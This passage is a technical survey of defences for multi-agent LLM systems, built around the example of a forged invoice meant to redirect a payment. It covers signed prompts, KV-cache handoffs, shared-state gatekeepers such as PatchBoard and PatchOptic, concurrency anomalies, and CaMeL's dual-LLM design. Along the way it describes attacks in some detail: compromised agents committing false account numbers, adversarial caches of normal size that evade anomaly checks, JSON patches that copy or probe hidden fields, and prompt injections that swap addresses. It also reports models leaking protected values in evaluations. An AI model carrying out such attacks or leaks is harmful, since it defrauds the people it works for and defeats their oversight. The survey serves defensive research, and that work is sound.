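Suppose an attacker controls the research agent and makes it send the bookkeeping agent a correctly signed message with the wrong account number. The research agent uses its own certificate and a valid token. Every check correctly passes because the message came from a holder of the research agent's keys and nobody changed it on the way. The checks cannot distinguish a compromised research agent from an uncompromised one that relied on a forged invoice, and they do not verify that the account belongs to the supplier.

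If the company discovers the fraud, authentication still lets it trace the number to the research agent, block that agent and look through its other messages.

A shared memory can undo much of this protection. SAGA's contact policy governs only conversations, so a research agent can reach the payments agent without the Provider's permission by writing to a store that the payments agent reads. An encrypted connection proves the sender's identity to the recipient, but once the bookkeeping agent has copied the account number into the shared memory, the payments agent cannot tell from the entry who supplied it unless the entry itself is signed.

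### Signed prompts and chained context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign the instructions that agents generate and keep a tamper-evident record of what the agents have done. When an agent turns a user's request into a narrower instruction, it signs the new prompt together with a policy. It also includes the signatures of the prompt it started from and of the user's original request. The policy lists allowed resources A and denied resources D, which the system works out from the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

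A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

A new prompt can therefore never gain a permission that its parent lacked, and anything denied at the start stays denied. A checkpoint verifies the signature and the policy before each tool runs. The paper proves four theorems about permissions, denials and the maximum length of a chain of prompts in a line or two each, because they follow almost directly from how the system combines policies.

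A chain of hashes protects the context, which here means an agent's conversation history and intermediate results. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. After each operation, the system computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

where σ is the signature on the request and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. If an attacker edits an old result, the later hashes no longer match. But the chain takes in each result as the tool returned it. If the research agent opens a forged invoice, the false account number enters the chain through an authorised operation, and the chain then preserves it as faithfully as it would the real one.

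Rajagopalan and Rao report 100 per cent detection, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8 per cent, but they publish little evidence for these figures. They divide attacks into six categories, which they call exhaustive, and their results table lists one representative attack for each, such as inserting "User has admin role" into the context. They promise the full evaluation in appendices to be released on acceptance. Without the number of attempts, or the harmless requests used to measure false positives, readers can infer little from the detection and false-positive rates about how often the system would fail.

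The defense against one of the six categories, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request to look innocent, also depends on a language model or similar model. This defense is an optional layer that scores how far the agent has drifted from the user's original intent, and it is not a trusted non-generative component. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells security for AI agents, and the system extends the company's platform, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The paper acknowledges that its signatures and policies do not verify intent or stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

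### Messages that nobody can read

Signatures work on any data, but a person or program can judge a message's content only if the message is readable. Some recent systems give up readable messages for speed and accuracy. As a language model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which its attention mechanism uses to process later tokens. If two agents run the same model, one can pass these stored numbers, called the KV cache, to the other, which continues as if it had read the text itself.

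Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this on questions whose evidence they had split among several specialist agents. Each specialist sent a coordinator its cache and a short readable statement. On 65 problems with the small model Qwen3-4B, 33.8 per cent of answers were exactly correct with caches and 23.1 per cent with text alone. That difference could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the figures were 45.0 and 24.4 per cent. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per problem in the smaller test.

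The researchers then corrupted one specialist's cache but left its readable statement plausible. Replacing part of the cache with random values reduced correct answers from 32.3 per cent to zero. A verifier that read only the statements brought accuracy back to 15.4 per cent. A check for numbers of unusual size caught the corrupted cache in all 65 problems, with no false alarms. But an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model could search for harmful values of normal size. This attack cut accuracy to 7.7 per cent, and the check caught it in none of the 65 cases.

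A message authentication code, a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce, gave a firmer but narrower guarantee. Brito and Baquero computed it over a hash of the cache together with the specialist's identity, the session, the model and the readable statement. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Any correct implementation should achieve this, and the replayed records contained descriptions of the caches rather than all their values. Separate small tests confirmed that changing a single value caused rejection. The tag makes it possible to detect changes made after a specialist has sent its cache, but it doesn't protect against a compromised specialist that puts a valid tag on a malicious cache.

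Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, try to narrow that gap with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the sending agent adds to the cache's numbers using its own secret key. They report 100 per cent detection over 1,500 handoffs with no false positives. They argue that a compromised agent cannot produce a valid watermark without the key, but each agent in their design has its own key. They therefore concede in their threat model that later checks in the pipeline only partly address an agent that watermarks its own corrupted output.

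For the invoice, unreadable messages would prevent a more useful check than any of these. A payment component can compare an account number in a text field with the supplier register, but it has no reliable rule for finding that number in a KV cache. Even if the agents exchange caches while they work, the final payment request should be required to use readable fields.

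## A deterministic gatekeeper for shared state: PatchBoard

SAGA controls which agents may talk to each other, but an agent can still reach others by writing to a memory they read. PatchBoard, a design from May 2026, puts a deterministic gatekeeper, called the kernel, in front of this kind of shared memory. Its agents, called workers, share one structured record instead of sending each other messages. A worker can change the record only by proposing an edit, which the kernel accepts or rejects.

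The record is in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, which can contain further fields. Every field has a path, such as `/invoice/account` for the account field inside the invoice. Workers write their edits in JSON Patch, a list of operations that a program applies in order until all have succeeded or one fails (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013, *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*). An operation can add, remove, replace, move or copy a value, or test whether a field holds a given value.

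### From request to committed edit

1. A language model called the Architect reads the user's request and writes a blueprint for the task. The blueprint contains a schema, which lists the fields of the record and the type of value each may hold. It also contains a write contract for each worker, which lists the paths that worker may change, and rules for which worker acts after which event.
2. The kernel checks the blueprint against a fixed template and rejects it if it is malformed. Otherwise it creates the empty record.
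3. When a worker's turn comes, the kernel assembles a limited view for it: the current task, the fields it may read, the relevant part of the schema and the reasons for recent rejections. If the view would be too long, the kernel replaces older and less important collections with summaries. The worker can request the full items.
4. The worker proposes a patch.
5. The kernel checks that the patch is valid JSON Patch, uses only permitted operations, refers to paths that exist and stays within the worker's contract. It also checks that the worker was not looking at an outdated view, which matters when agents write at the same time.
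6. The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy of the record. It checks the copy against the schema and against any invariants, which are rules that must hold after every change.
7. If every check passes, the kernel commits the change. Either way, it logs the worker, a hash of the view that the worker saw, the patch and the outcome.

Committed edits trigger the next worker. The kernel also counts invalid patches, edits that change nothing, and returns to earlier states. Past a set threshold, it can order a retry, hand the task to another worker, or stop the run.

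PatchBoard guarantees that if the initial record satisfies the schema, every later one does too, whatever the workers propose. The reasoning is the same as in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. This argument concerns the design and does not prove anything about the kernel's code. It assumes that the kernel is correct and the blueprint is sound. It also assumes complete mediation, so the payments agent must not be able to take an account number from an e-mail instead of the record.

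### Three edits to the invoice

Suppose the record for the supplier's invoice starts like this:

```json
{
  "invoice": {
    "supplier": "S-42",
    "amount": null,
    "account": null,
    "approved": false,
    "paid": false
  }
}
```

The schema requires the amount to be empty or a positive number, and the account to be empty or a string of ten digits. The research agent may write the supplier, amount and account. Only the bookkeeping agent may write `approved`, and only the payments agent may write `paid`. An invariant forbids approval while the amount or account is empty.

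The research agent reads the invoice and proposes:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/invoice/approved", "value": false},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/amount", "value": 4200},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/account", "value": "4471902268"}
]
```

The test passes because nobody has approved the invoice yet. Both changed fields are in the research agent's contract, and the values have the right types, so the kernel commits the edit.

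Next, the research agent opens an attachment containing a forged note of approval, takes it for a real one and proposes:

```json
[
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/approved", "value": true}
]
```

The patch is well formed, the schema allows the value, and the invariant holds because the amount and account are now filled in. But `approved` is not in the research agent's contract, so the kernel rejects the edit. The kernel never reads the note, so how convincing it was makes no difference.

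The supplier then sends a corrected invoice with a new amount and a new account, and the research agent proposes:

```json
[
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/account", "value": "4471902275"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/amount", "value": "4,350 euros"}
]
```

This time the research agent has permission to write both fields. The kernel applies the patch to its copy, finds text where the schema requires a number, and discards the copy. The new account number isn't saved either, so no other agent sees a record that combines the new account with the old amount. The research agent sees the reason for the rejection in its next view and can try again with 4350.

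### A valid edit that is false

Now suppose the corrected invoice was a forgery, and the research agent copies the attacker's account number from it before anyone has approved the payment:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/invoice/approved", "value": false},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/account", "value": "9905513874"}
]
```

The kernel commits this edit because the right agent has written ten digits into a field it may change. An invariant could catch the false number by comparing it with a protected supplier register, but only if someone thought to add that rule. Proof checkers raise the broader question of whether a component can check that content is true.

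The PatchBoard paper compares how the system handles invalid and false edits by injecting 200 faults of each kind. It also tests two "blackboards", shared memories without PatchBoard's write contracts, one plain and one structured as JSON. The table shows the share of faults that each system accepted.

| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
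| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

A correct kernel should produce these zeros, so they mainly confirm that the code does what its developers intended. The JSON blackboard stopped most malformed edits but accepted half of the unauthorised ones, which shows why a schema also needs write contracts. PatchBoard accepted fewer false claims than the blackboards, but because a false claim can satisfy any schema, this improvement may come from the language-model workers that check evidence.

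Malformed output may also be the smaller problem in practice. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, describe a related design from IBM Research, in which a validator checks the output of each pipeline stage before saving it. With GPT-4, the output failed the schema in 2 of 100 stage runs on one task and in none of 40 on another. Both samples are small, and the model ran at its least random setting. Asthana and colleagues add that, between stages, a person can inspect a short, structured record, correct a value and resume, or stop the pipeline if the record breaks a rule that the schema cannot express. For the invoice, an employee could phone the supplier at that point.

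### Results on household tasks

The main test of PatchBoard used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. The developers compared PatchBoard with teams built in two existing frameworks, LangGraph and Flock, all running on the model Qwen-plus. The LangGraph team had a supervisor that consulted a planner, an actor and a critic. The Flock team had a planner and an executor that exchanged typed items on a blackboard. Each system played 126 games five times, for a total of 630 episodes per system, with a limit of 20 steps per episode.

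| System | Episodes solved | Success rate | Tokens per success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 | about 38,500 |
| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 | about 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 | about 113,400 |

Tokens per success is the average number of tokens per episode divided by the success rate, so the last column multiplies tokens per success by the success rate to recover the average per episode. PatchBoard and Flock used about the same number of tokens per episode, so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success almost entirely because it solved more games.

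Shared memory alone does not explain the result, since both blackboards solved fewer games than PatchBoard. Removing the patches and schema more than doubled the tokens used per success. Removing the limited views reduced the success rate by a similar amount, and removing other parts had smaller effects. The smallest of three limits on view size, 1,000 characters, worked best. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving workers less to read, which helps them focus but does not depend on the kernel refusing anything.

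PatchBoard's advantage on ALFWorld may not carry over to other tasks. ALFWorld has clearly defined states and goals, and PatchBoard's developers configured the rival systems. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires evidence from several documents, the three systems had similar accuracy, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

These tests measure reliability, not resistance to attackers. Nobody in ALFWorld was trying to deceive the agents, and the injected faults did not adapt to the defence, so we can't use the 84.6 per cent success rate to estimate how often a forged invoice would get through. Some of the error correction also depended on a model. In one published run, the acting worker tried to put the apple on the table before walking there, and another worker, a language model acting as verifier, caught the mistake. An attacker might be able to fool that verifier.

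### Edits that read hidden fields

A rule about where an agent may write does not fully control what it can reveal. Suppose the shared record also contains the highest price the company would pay this supplier. The research agent cannot see that field, but it can write a note that the company will send back with the invoice. If it is compromised, it could propose:

```json
[
  {"op": "copy", "from": "/purchasing/max_price", "path": "/invoice/note"}
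]
```

A kernel that checks only the destination would accept this patch and copy the secret for the agent. A test operation can also leak the price. The patch succeeds only if the guessed value is right, so the agent could try one price after another.

*PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai and Cai, 2026) closes this gap by giving each step of a workflow three regions of the record: R, which the agent may see; W, which it may change; and P, which its patch may read from while the program applies it. P must lie inside R. The verifier accepts a patch only if every path it changes is in W and every path it reads is in P. The source of a move must be in both W and P, because moving a value also deletes the original. If agent A delegates work to agent B, B's regions must lie inside A's, much as permissions can only shrink along Rajagopalan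 and Rao's chains of signed prompts.

Bai and Cai tested the patch-source check without a model by submitting nine fixed patches that named hidden fields. PatchOptic rejected all nine. A system that checked only the workflow phase and the paths being written rejected one. A system that hid the fields from the agent but did not check its patches accepted all nine.

They also ran live agents on 46 cases from finance, medicine, software and other fields, ten times each. Some cases tempted the agent to reveal protected values. When GPT-5-mini was the agent and could see the whole record, it leaked protected content in 26 to 32 per cent of runs, depending on the setting. The complete verifier did little to prevent this (27.6 per cent), because an agent that has read a secret can type it into a permitted field. When PatchOptic also hid the protected fields, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent, or about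 one run in 460. In the one case where leaks remained, the agent had guessed a hidden medical diagnosis from the visible information. Another GPT-5-mini reviewed suspected leaks, so the rates depend partly on its judgement.

PatchOptic protects the confidentiality of a record better than its correctness. With the weaker Mistral 7B as the agent, hiding the protected fields reduced the number of exact copies of protected values in accepted edits from nine per round to none. But PatchOptic rejected only 3 of the 24 cases per round that it should have rejected, compared with 6 when the agent saw the full record. An agent that cannot see a secret often invents a value, and the invented value may satisfy every rule.

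### Who writes the rules

Bai and Cai assume that whoever writes the regions can be trusted, and their verifier enforces a mistaken region exactly as written. In PatchBoard, a language model called the Architect writes the rules. It might give the research agent a contract for `/invoice` instead of listing the three fields the agent needs. If the contract covers everything below that path, the research agent can approve its own invoice, and the kernel will accept the edit it rejected earlier. The check on the blueprint would not catch this, because a contract for a whole object can be as well formed as a contract for one field.

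The Architect's output is therefore part of PatchBoard's trusted computing base, even though the kernel contains no model. This is less risky than having a model judge every edit, because the Architect runs only once, before the workers have read any e-mails, and the rules can be inspected afterwards. But an attacker could influence the Architect through an e-mail pasted into the user's request, and an honest mistake by the Architect would have the same effect as an attack.

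In the ALFWorld tests, schemas that the Architect wrote for each task led to more solved games and lower costs than fixed schemas. This supports using a model to write schemas for convenience, but it does not show that the contracts were tight, because agents can still solve a game under a contract that is too broad. A company that pays invoices every day could have an employee review one blueprint, then reuse it for every payment. Human review would be much harder when agents get a new kind of task each time.

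Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, starts from a description written by a person. An expert sets out the domain as an ontology, a structured account of its things, processes and rules. A language model then derives the rest:

- For roles, it lists the data that each process reads or writes, groups processes that use much the same data, and makes each group a job for one agent.
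- For invariants, it collects the policy rules in the ontology and the conditions that must hold before each process can start.
- It converts the result into code, which runs on an architecture called Agentic Redux.

Sterling divides the work this way because studies have found language models worse than people at creating ontologies, while one benchmark found them better at reasoning over existing ones. The model still writes the rules the software enforces, but a person can check them against a source the model did not write. Sterling suggests following a case from start to finish and checking at every step that the invariants block everything the expert would forbid. For the invoice, this review should reveal that nothing prevents the account from being changed after approval.

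Agentic Redux resembles PatchBoard. Each agent reads part of the state and proposes changes, and a "meta-agent", which despite its name is a deterministic checklist, accepts them, rejects them or escalates them to a person. Because the meta-agent can read the whole state, it can enforce rules that no single agent has the information to check. One of Sterling's examples is drug-test billing in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days is covered for three detailed tests in 90 days, but a new positive result reduces this to one every seven days. A billing agent that had not yet received the positive result would wrongly treat another test that week as covered.

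The main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, even if the agents are hostile or the code that carries out their changes is faulty. This works because the meta-agent, like PatchBoard, checks each new state before committing it. An invariant here can depend only on the new state, not on the previous one. To forbid a change of account after approval, the record would therefore have to store the approved account number separately, and an invariant would have to require that the two numbers match. Another theorem guarantees exactly one permanent log entry for each decision.

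A language model wrote about 90 per cent of the text of the formal proofs. Sterling found errors in earlier versions and judged the final ones sound after reading them. The central argument is simple enough to be credible without the formal details. However, the theorems apply to a mathematical model of the system, and Sterling recommends an extra layer of monitoring because real software has bugs. Working code exists for the billing system and for a system that handles the disclosure of security flaws, but there is no measurement of how often the derived invariants miss a rule. The guarantee does not cover cases where the invariants fail to capture the real policy.

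A human supervisor who receives a proposal can commit a change that breaks the invariants, so the guarantee holds only if every change the supervisor makes preserves them. An attacker who cannot get a false proposal past the gatekeeper therefore still has a reason to pressure the supervisor, for example by claiming that a payment is urgent.

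## Preventing conflicts when agents write at the same time

Before PatchBoard's kernel accepts an edit, it checks that the worker's view was not outdated. LLM agents need this check more than most programs do. A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent spends seconds or minutes generating text between reading a record and writing its result, and other agents can change the record in the meantime.

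This can cause a lost update, in which one write silently erases another. Suppose the research and bookkeeping agents each save the whole invoice record instead of single fields:

| Time | Event | Saved record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The research agent reads the record to correct the amount | Version 7: 4,200 euros, ready to pay |
| 10:00:05 | The bookkeeping agent reads the record to compare it with the order | Version 7 |
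| 10:00:20 | The bookkeeping agent finds that the goods never arrived and saves a hold | Version 8: 4,200 euros, on hold |
| 10:00:40 | The research agent saves its copy with the new amount | Version 9: 4,350 euros, ready to pay |
| 10:00:45 | The payments agent reads the record and pays | Version 9 |

Neither agent made a mistake. The research agent had copied the record before the hold existed, so saving the copy removed the hold.

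*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces such losses in existing software. On Letta, a platform for agents with memory, four agents repeatedly added steps to a shared plan, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list vanished at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) also reports silent overwrites in 20 of 20 trials with four agents writing to one shared key, as expected from a store that keeps whichever write arrives last.

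### Four concurrency anomalies

A concurrency anomaly is a wrong result caused by the timing of operations, even though each agent did its job properly. Khan defines four that can occur in a single shared store.

- **Stale generation.** An agent writes something based on a value that has since changed. If agent A reads a value at time r and writes its result at time w, and agent B replaces the value with a different one at time b, the anomaly occurs when r < b < w. The lost hold is one example, but it can happen without any work disappearing. The bookkeeping agent might approve 4,200 euros just after the research agent has changed the amount to 4,350, which leaves an approval on an amount that nobody checked.
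- **Phantom tool.** An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes or changes before the call. If a new version of the bank's payment tool expects cents instead of euros, a payment of 4,200 euros becomes one of 42.
- **Causal cascade.** The system withdraws a write but keeps later work that relied on it. For example, it might cancel the research agent's correction to the amount but leave the bookkeeping agent's approval of that correction in place.
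- **Tool-effect reordering.** An agent requests several actions in one order and they take effect in another. If the payments agent updates the supplier's account details at the bank and then sends the money, a reversal would send the money to the old account.

### Locks, snapshots and ordered commits

With locking, an agent locks the record before reading it and keeps the lock until it has written its result. No other agent can change the record in between, so stale generation cannot occur. The drawback is that the record stays locked the whole time the model is generating.

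Snapshot isolation lets agents work at the same time, each from a fixed version of the data. An agent's output may still be based on stale data, because the data may change while the agent is generating. The store must therefore also check, when the agent commits its write, whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the store aborts the write and the agent has to start again.

Ordinary snapshot isolation skips this check for an agent that writes nothing to the store. That is risky with LLM agents because an agent can read an outdated ticket, write nothing, and still send another agent a decision based on it. A stricter form, serialisable snapshot isolation, checks these agents too.

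The other three anomalies need further rules:

- To prevent causal cascades, the runtime records which earlier writes each piece of work relied on, directly or indirectly. When it withdraws a write, it also withdraws everything that relied on it. It has to do this before the dependent work reaches the outside world, since it cannot recall an e-mail.
- To keep effects in order, the runtime can wait for each tool call to finish before starting the next. Alternatively, it can let calls run together but hold back their effects. If call i finishes at time cᵢ, the runtime releases the effect of call k at max(c₁, …, cₖ). This maximum never decreases as k grows, so no effect can overtake an earlier one.
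- To prevent phantom tools, the runtime records the tool's version when the agent reads the list of tools. It then either uses that version or aborts if the tool has changed.

In databases, an isolation level is a promise to exclude certain anomalies. Khan arranges the rules into five levels. The lowest excludes nothing, and each higher level excludes one more anomaly, in the order stale generation, causal cascade, reordering and phantom tool. This order is a practical choice, and the other 23 possible orders would be equally valid.

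### Proofs and tests

Khan first used TLC, a model checker that works through the possible sequences of events in a small model. With at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations, TLC found an example of each anomaly. These examples also apply to larger systems, because adding idle agents would not remove them.

The prevention claims rest on proofs in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus checked 274 proof obligations, covering both the code that detects the anomalies and the code that prevents them. The proofs depend on Verus and its standard library being correct, on two assumptions about how the program encodes names and empty values, and on three unproved statements about the lock that controls threads' access to shared data.

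The tests compared runs with and without prevention. The table shows how often each anomaly occurred.

| Anomaly | Scripted runs: without, then with | Runs with language models: without, then with |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | 21% of 700, then 0% | 33 of 100, then 0 with locking or 3 with ordinary snapshot isolation |
| Causal cascade | 1,000 of 1,000, then 0 of 1,000 | 120 of 120, then 0 of 120 |
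| Tool-effect reordering | 1,000 of 1,000, then 0 of 1,000 | 24 of 33, then 0 of 33 |
| Phantom tool | 1,000 of 1,000, then 0 of 1,000 | Not tested |

The scripted runs used no language model and forced the conflict, so the result of 1,000 out of 1,000 doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. The zeros confirm that the code behaves as the proofs predict. In the live cascade test, a supervising model withdrew 120 of 600 plans after another agent had already acted on them, and Khan replayed each session with and without the rule. The stale-generation figures come from a workload in which three agents handled a support ticket. That workload tested only the ordinary form of snapshot isolation, although the proofs also cover the stricter one.

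The reordering test used LangGraph's own tool-running component and simulated tools for setting up a database. When a model requested several steps at once, LangGraph started them together and the fastest took effect first, so one run sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. The conversation record still listed the steps in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the problem.

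It is unclear how common these anomalies are. Khan found no stale generation in 600 public traces of existing multi-agent systems, but few of the agents in those traces read and wrote the same data.

### What prevention costs

Snapshot isolation added little to token use in Khan's live sessions. In the most sensitive comparison, with 30 pairs of sessions, it used about 8 per cent more tokens on a workload where one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. Khan fixed the chance of an abort at 5 per cent in that test. Locking raised the cost of handling the support ticket to 1.6 times the unprotected cost with GPT-4o and about 2.2 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Khan gives the range as 1.6 to 2.3 times. Locking added almost nothing to the cost of the two other workloads.

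These figures do not count discarded work. When an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session. In a separate test where agents repeated the discarded work, snapshot isolation required about one additional generation per abort.

### The assumption of deterministic generation

Khan's model assumes that an LLM always produces the same output for the same input. Some workflow engines enforce something similar by replaying recorded results after a crash, but the output of LLM agents usually varies from run to run. The proofs do not depend on the assumption, because they concern the order and content of reads and writes, whatever the LLM generates.

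The assumption that the model always gives the same answer to the same input matters for deciding whether a stale read did any harm. If it holds, any difference between the model's answers to the old and new values must come from the change in value. Otherwise, the agent might have written the same thing with either value, or something different by chance.

Khan tested this by giving agents the current value instead of the stale one and comparing their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, that of an engineer resolving a ticket in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. A language model judged the free-text answers. The detector correctly flagged the editor's reads as stale, but this made no difference because the editor was writing a definition that did not depend on what it had read.

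### S-Bus: working out what an agent read

To check a commit, the store must know what the agent read, and agents are poor at reporting this. In one of the S-Bus tests, a human annotator rejected about half of agents' claims to have used a particular record. S-Bus therefore keeps its own log. Agents fetch records from its server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the server notes which version of each record it sent to whom. When an agent wants to write, the server does the following:

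1. It locks the store against other writes.
2. It compares the current version of every other record in the agent's log with the version it sent. If any has changed, it rejects the write.
3. It checks that the record the agent is changing is still at the version the agent expected.
4. It saves the write, increases the version number and releases the lock.

The server holds this lock only during the check and the write, not while the model generates text.

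Khan tested S-Bus with four agents planning a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one part of the plan and read all four parts. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 commits relied on outdated information, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The check rejected about 15 writes per trial, nearly one for every write that succeeded. In other tests, PostgreSQL and Redis, two established databases, prevented outdated commits just as reliably, so the advantage of S-Bus is its automatic log rather than a stronger check.

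The log doesn't capture everything agents rely on. In one experiment, only 26.1 per cent of agents' references to shared records came with a fetch in the same step. Agents often worked from records they had fetched earlier, which S-Bus can still check if it keeps the log for the whole session. But if the research agent sends the bookkeeping agent an amount in a message, S-Bus has no record that the bookkeeping agent relied on it.

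Fetching the latest version also doesn't prove that the agent used it. Khan tried a wrapper that fetched the latest version before a commit but didn't make the model rewrite its answer. The version check passed, but the final state was as corrupted as with no check.

S-Bus works best when each agent writes to its own record. When several agents wrote to one shared text, a language model judged all of the results contradictory with the check on and 85.6 per cent contradictory with it off. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other.

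### CoAgent: repairing work instead of restarting it

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both long locks and complete restarts. In their main example, one agent repairs services that are running a faulty program version while another makes a test copy of one of those services. The first agent lists the services before the copy exists, and the second reads the faulty version before the repair. Both report success, but the copy still runs the faulty version. Giving each agent separate things to write would not have prevented this, because the two agents never wrote to the same thing.

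CoAgent aims for serialisability, meaning the result matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order. It fixes that order at the start but lets the agents work at the same time, and their writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. The later agent uses its model to decide whether the change affects its plan, and redoes only the affected steps. Each tool also registers a way to undo its writes, so CoAgent can reverse and reapply any that happened in the wrong order.

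On ten workloads with frequent conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. Its correctness was within 5 per cent of that baseline, and it used 15 per cent more tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast, partly because agents often blocked each other while waiting for locks. Checking at commit and restarting after a conflict was slower than running one agent at a time and used 83 per cent more tokens. Without any coordination, only 13 per cent of trials succeeded. The overhead of restarting is much higher than Khan's 8 per cent, probably because conflicts were much more common and each one discarded a whole task.

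CoAgent is only partly a trusted non-generative component, because its guarantee requires the notified model to identify correctly which steps a change affects. DeepSeek v4 flash misjudged a notification's relevance in 5 per cent of trials, and a compromised agent could ignore the notification. A payment is also harder to undo than a configuration change, since the recipient may already have withdrawn the money.

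### Checking and committing the same version

In a check-then-commit race, a record changes after a component checks it but before the component acts on it, so even a correct policy check can fail to prevent a bad action. Suppose the payment component reads version 9 of an invoice and finds its account number in the supplier register. The research agent then saves version 10, with a different account number, before the payment component calls the bank. If the payment component rereads the number to fill in the payment, it sends money to an account it never checked.

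*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) requires the check and the commit to use the same version of the state, either by performing them as one uninterrupted operation or by repeating the check whenever the version changes. The paper presents this as a requirement for future implementations and does not build or prove it. S-Bus performs its version check and commit as one uninterrupted operation by holding a single lock throughout. A policy check would have to happen under that lock too.

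A lock on the shared memory does not extend to the bank, so the payment component should check the policy, mark the approval as used and save a payment order with the exact account and amount in one step. It should then send the bank those saved values without reading the invoice again. Nasiri and colleagues also require a lasting record of the intended action and a rule that either makes repeating the action harmless or lets the system compensate for it. If the component crashes after contacting the bank, it can resend the order under the same reference number, provided the bank recognises duplicates and pays only once.

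### Consistent but dishonest writes

Both of Khan's papers assume that agents are not trying to cheat. A compromised research agent can read the latest version, wait its turn and commit the attacker's account number. Because this write is correctly ordered, its timing does not distinguish it from an honest correction.

A compromised agent could also use these protections to stop others from working. It could hold a lock indefinitely, or keep changing a record that the bookkeeping agent has to read, so that every approval fails the version check. Even without an attacker, about 86 per cent of attempts failed when 16 agents wrote to one record in S-Bus. If attempts were independent, an agent would need about 20 for a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Time limits on locks and caps on how often each agent may write would make these attacks harder, but they would not stop an attacker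 from getting the false account number paid, because that takes only one write.

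## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read: CaMeL

PatchBoard and S-Bus check an agent's writes after it has read the supplier's e-mail, when the e-mail may already have changed what the agent is trying to do. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, a language model that never sees the e-mail writes the whole plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then carries it out.

### The dual-LLM pattern

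The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes work between the two models.

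Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The controller fetches the e-mail, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller sends the e-mail's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and shows it to the user when the privileged model outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only if it can check that output, for example against a fixed list of categories.

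Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, describes another weakness. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then performs the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

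### Control flow and data flow

A task's control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Its data flow is which values pass from one step to the next. The dual-LLM pattern protects only the control flow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, finds that an injection cannot make such an agent call additional tools but can make an answer wrong.

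CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", protects the control flow in the same way and adds checks on the data flow. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model, here called the planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program step by step and records which values each new value came from.
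3. When a step involves reading free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a format the program specifies, such as an e-mail address.
4. Every value carries capabilities, which are tags that record its source and who may receive it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the capabilities of the arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

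The interpreter and the policy check are the trusted non-generative components.

### The invoice as a program

Suppose for now that a single CaMeL agent does the work of all three invoice agents. An employee asks it to pay supplier S-42's latest invoice if the amount matches order PO-118. The planner might write:

```python
order = get_order("PO-118")
email = get_latest_email(supplier="S-42")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
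    "Find the amount and account number.",
    email, output_schema=Invoice)

if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(supplier="S-42",
        account=invoice.account,
        amount=order.amount)
```

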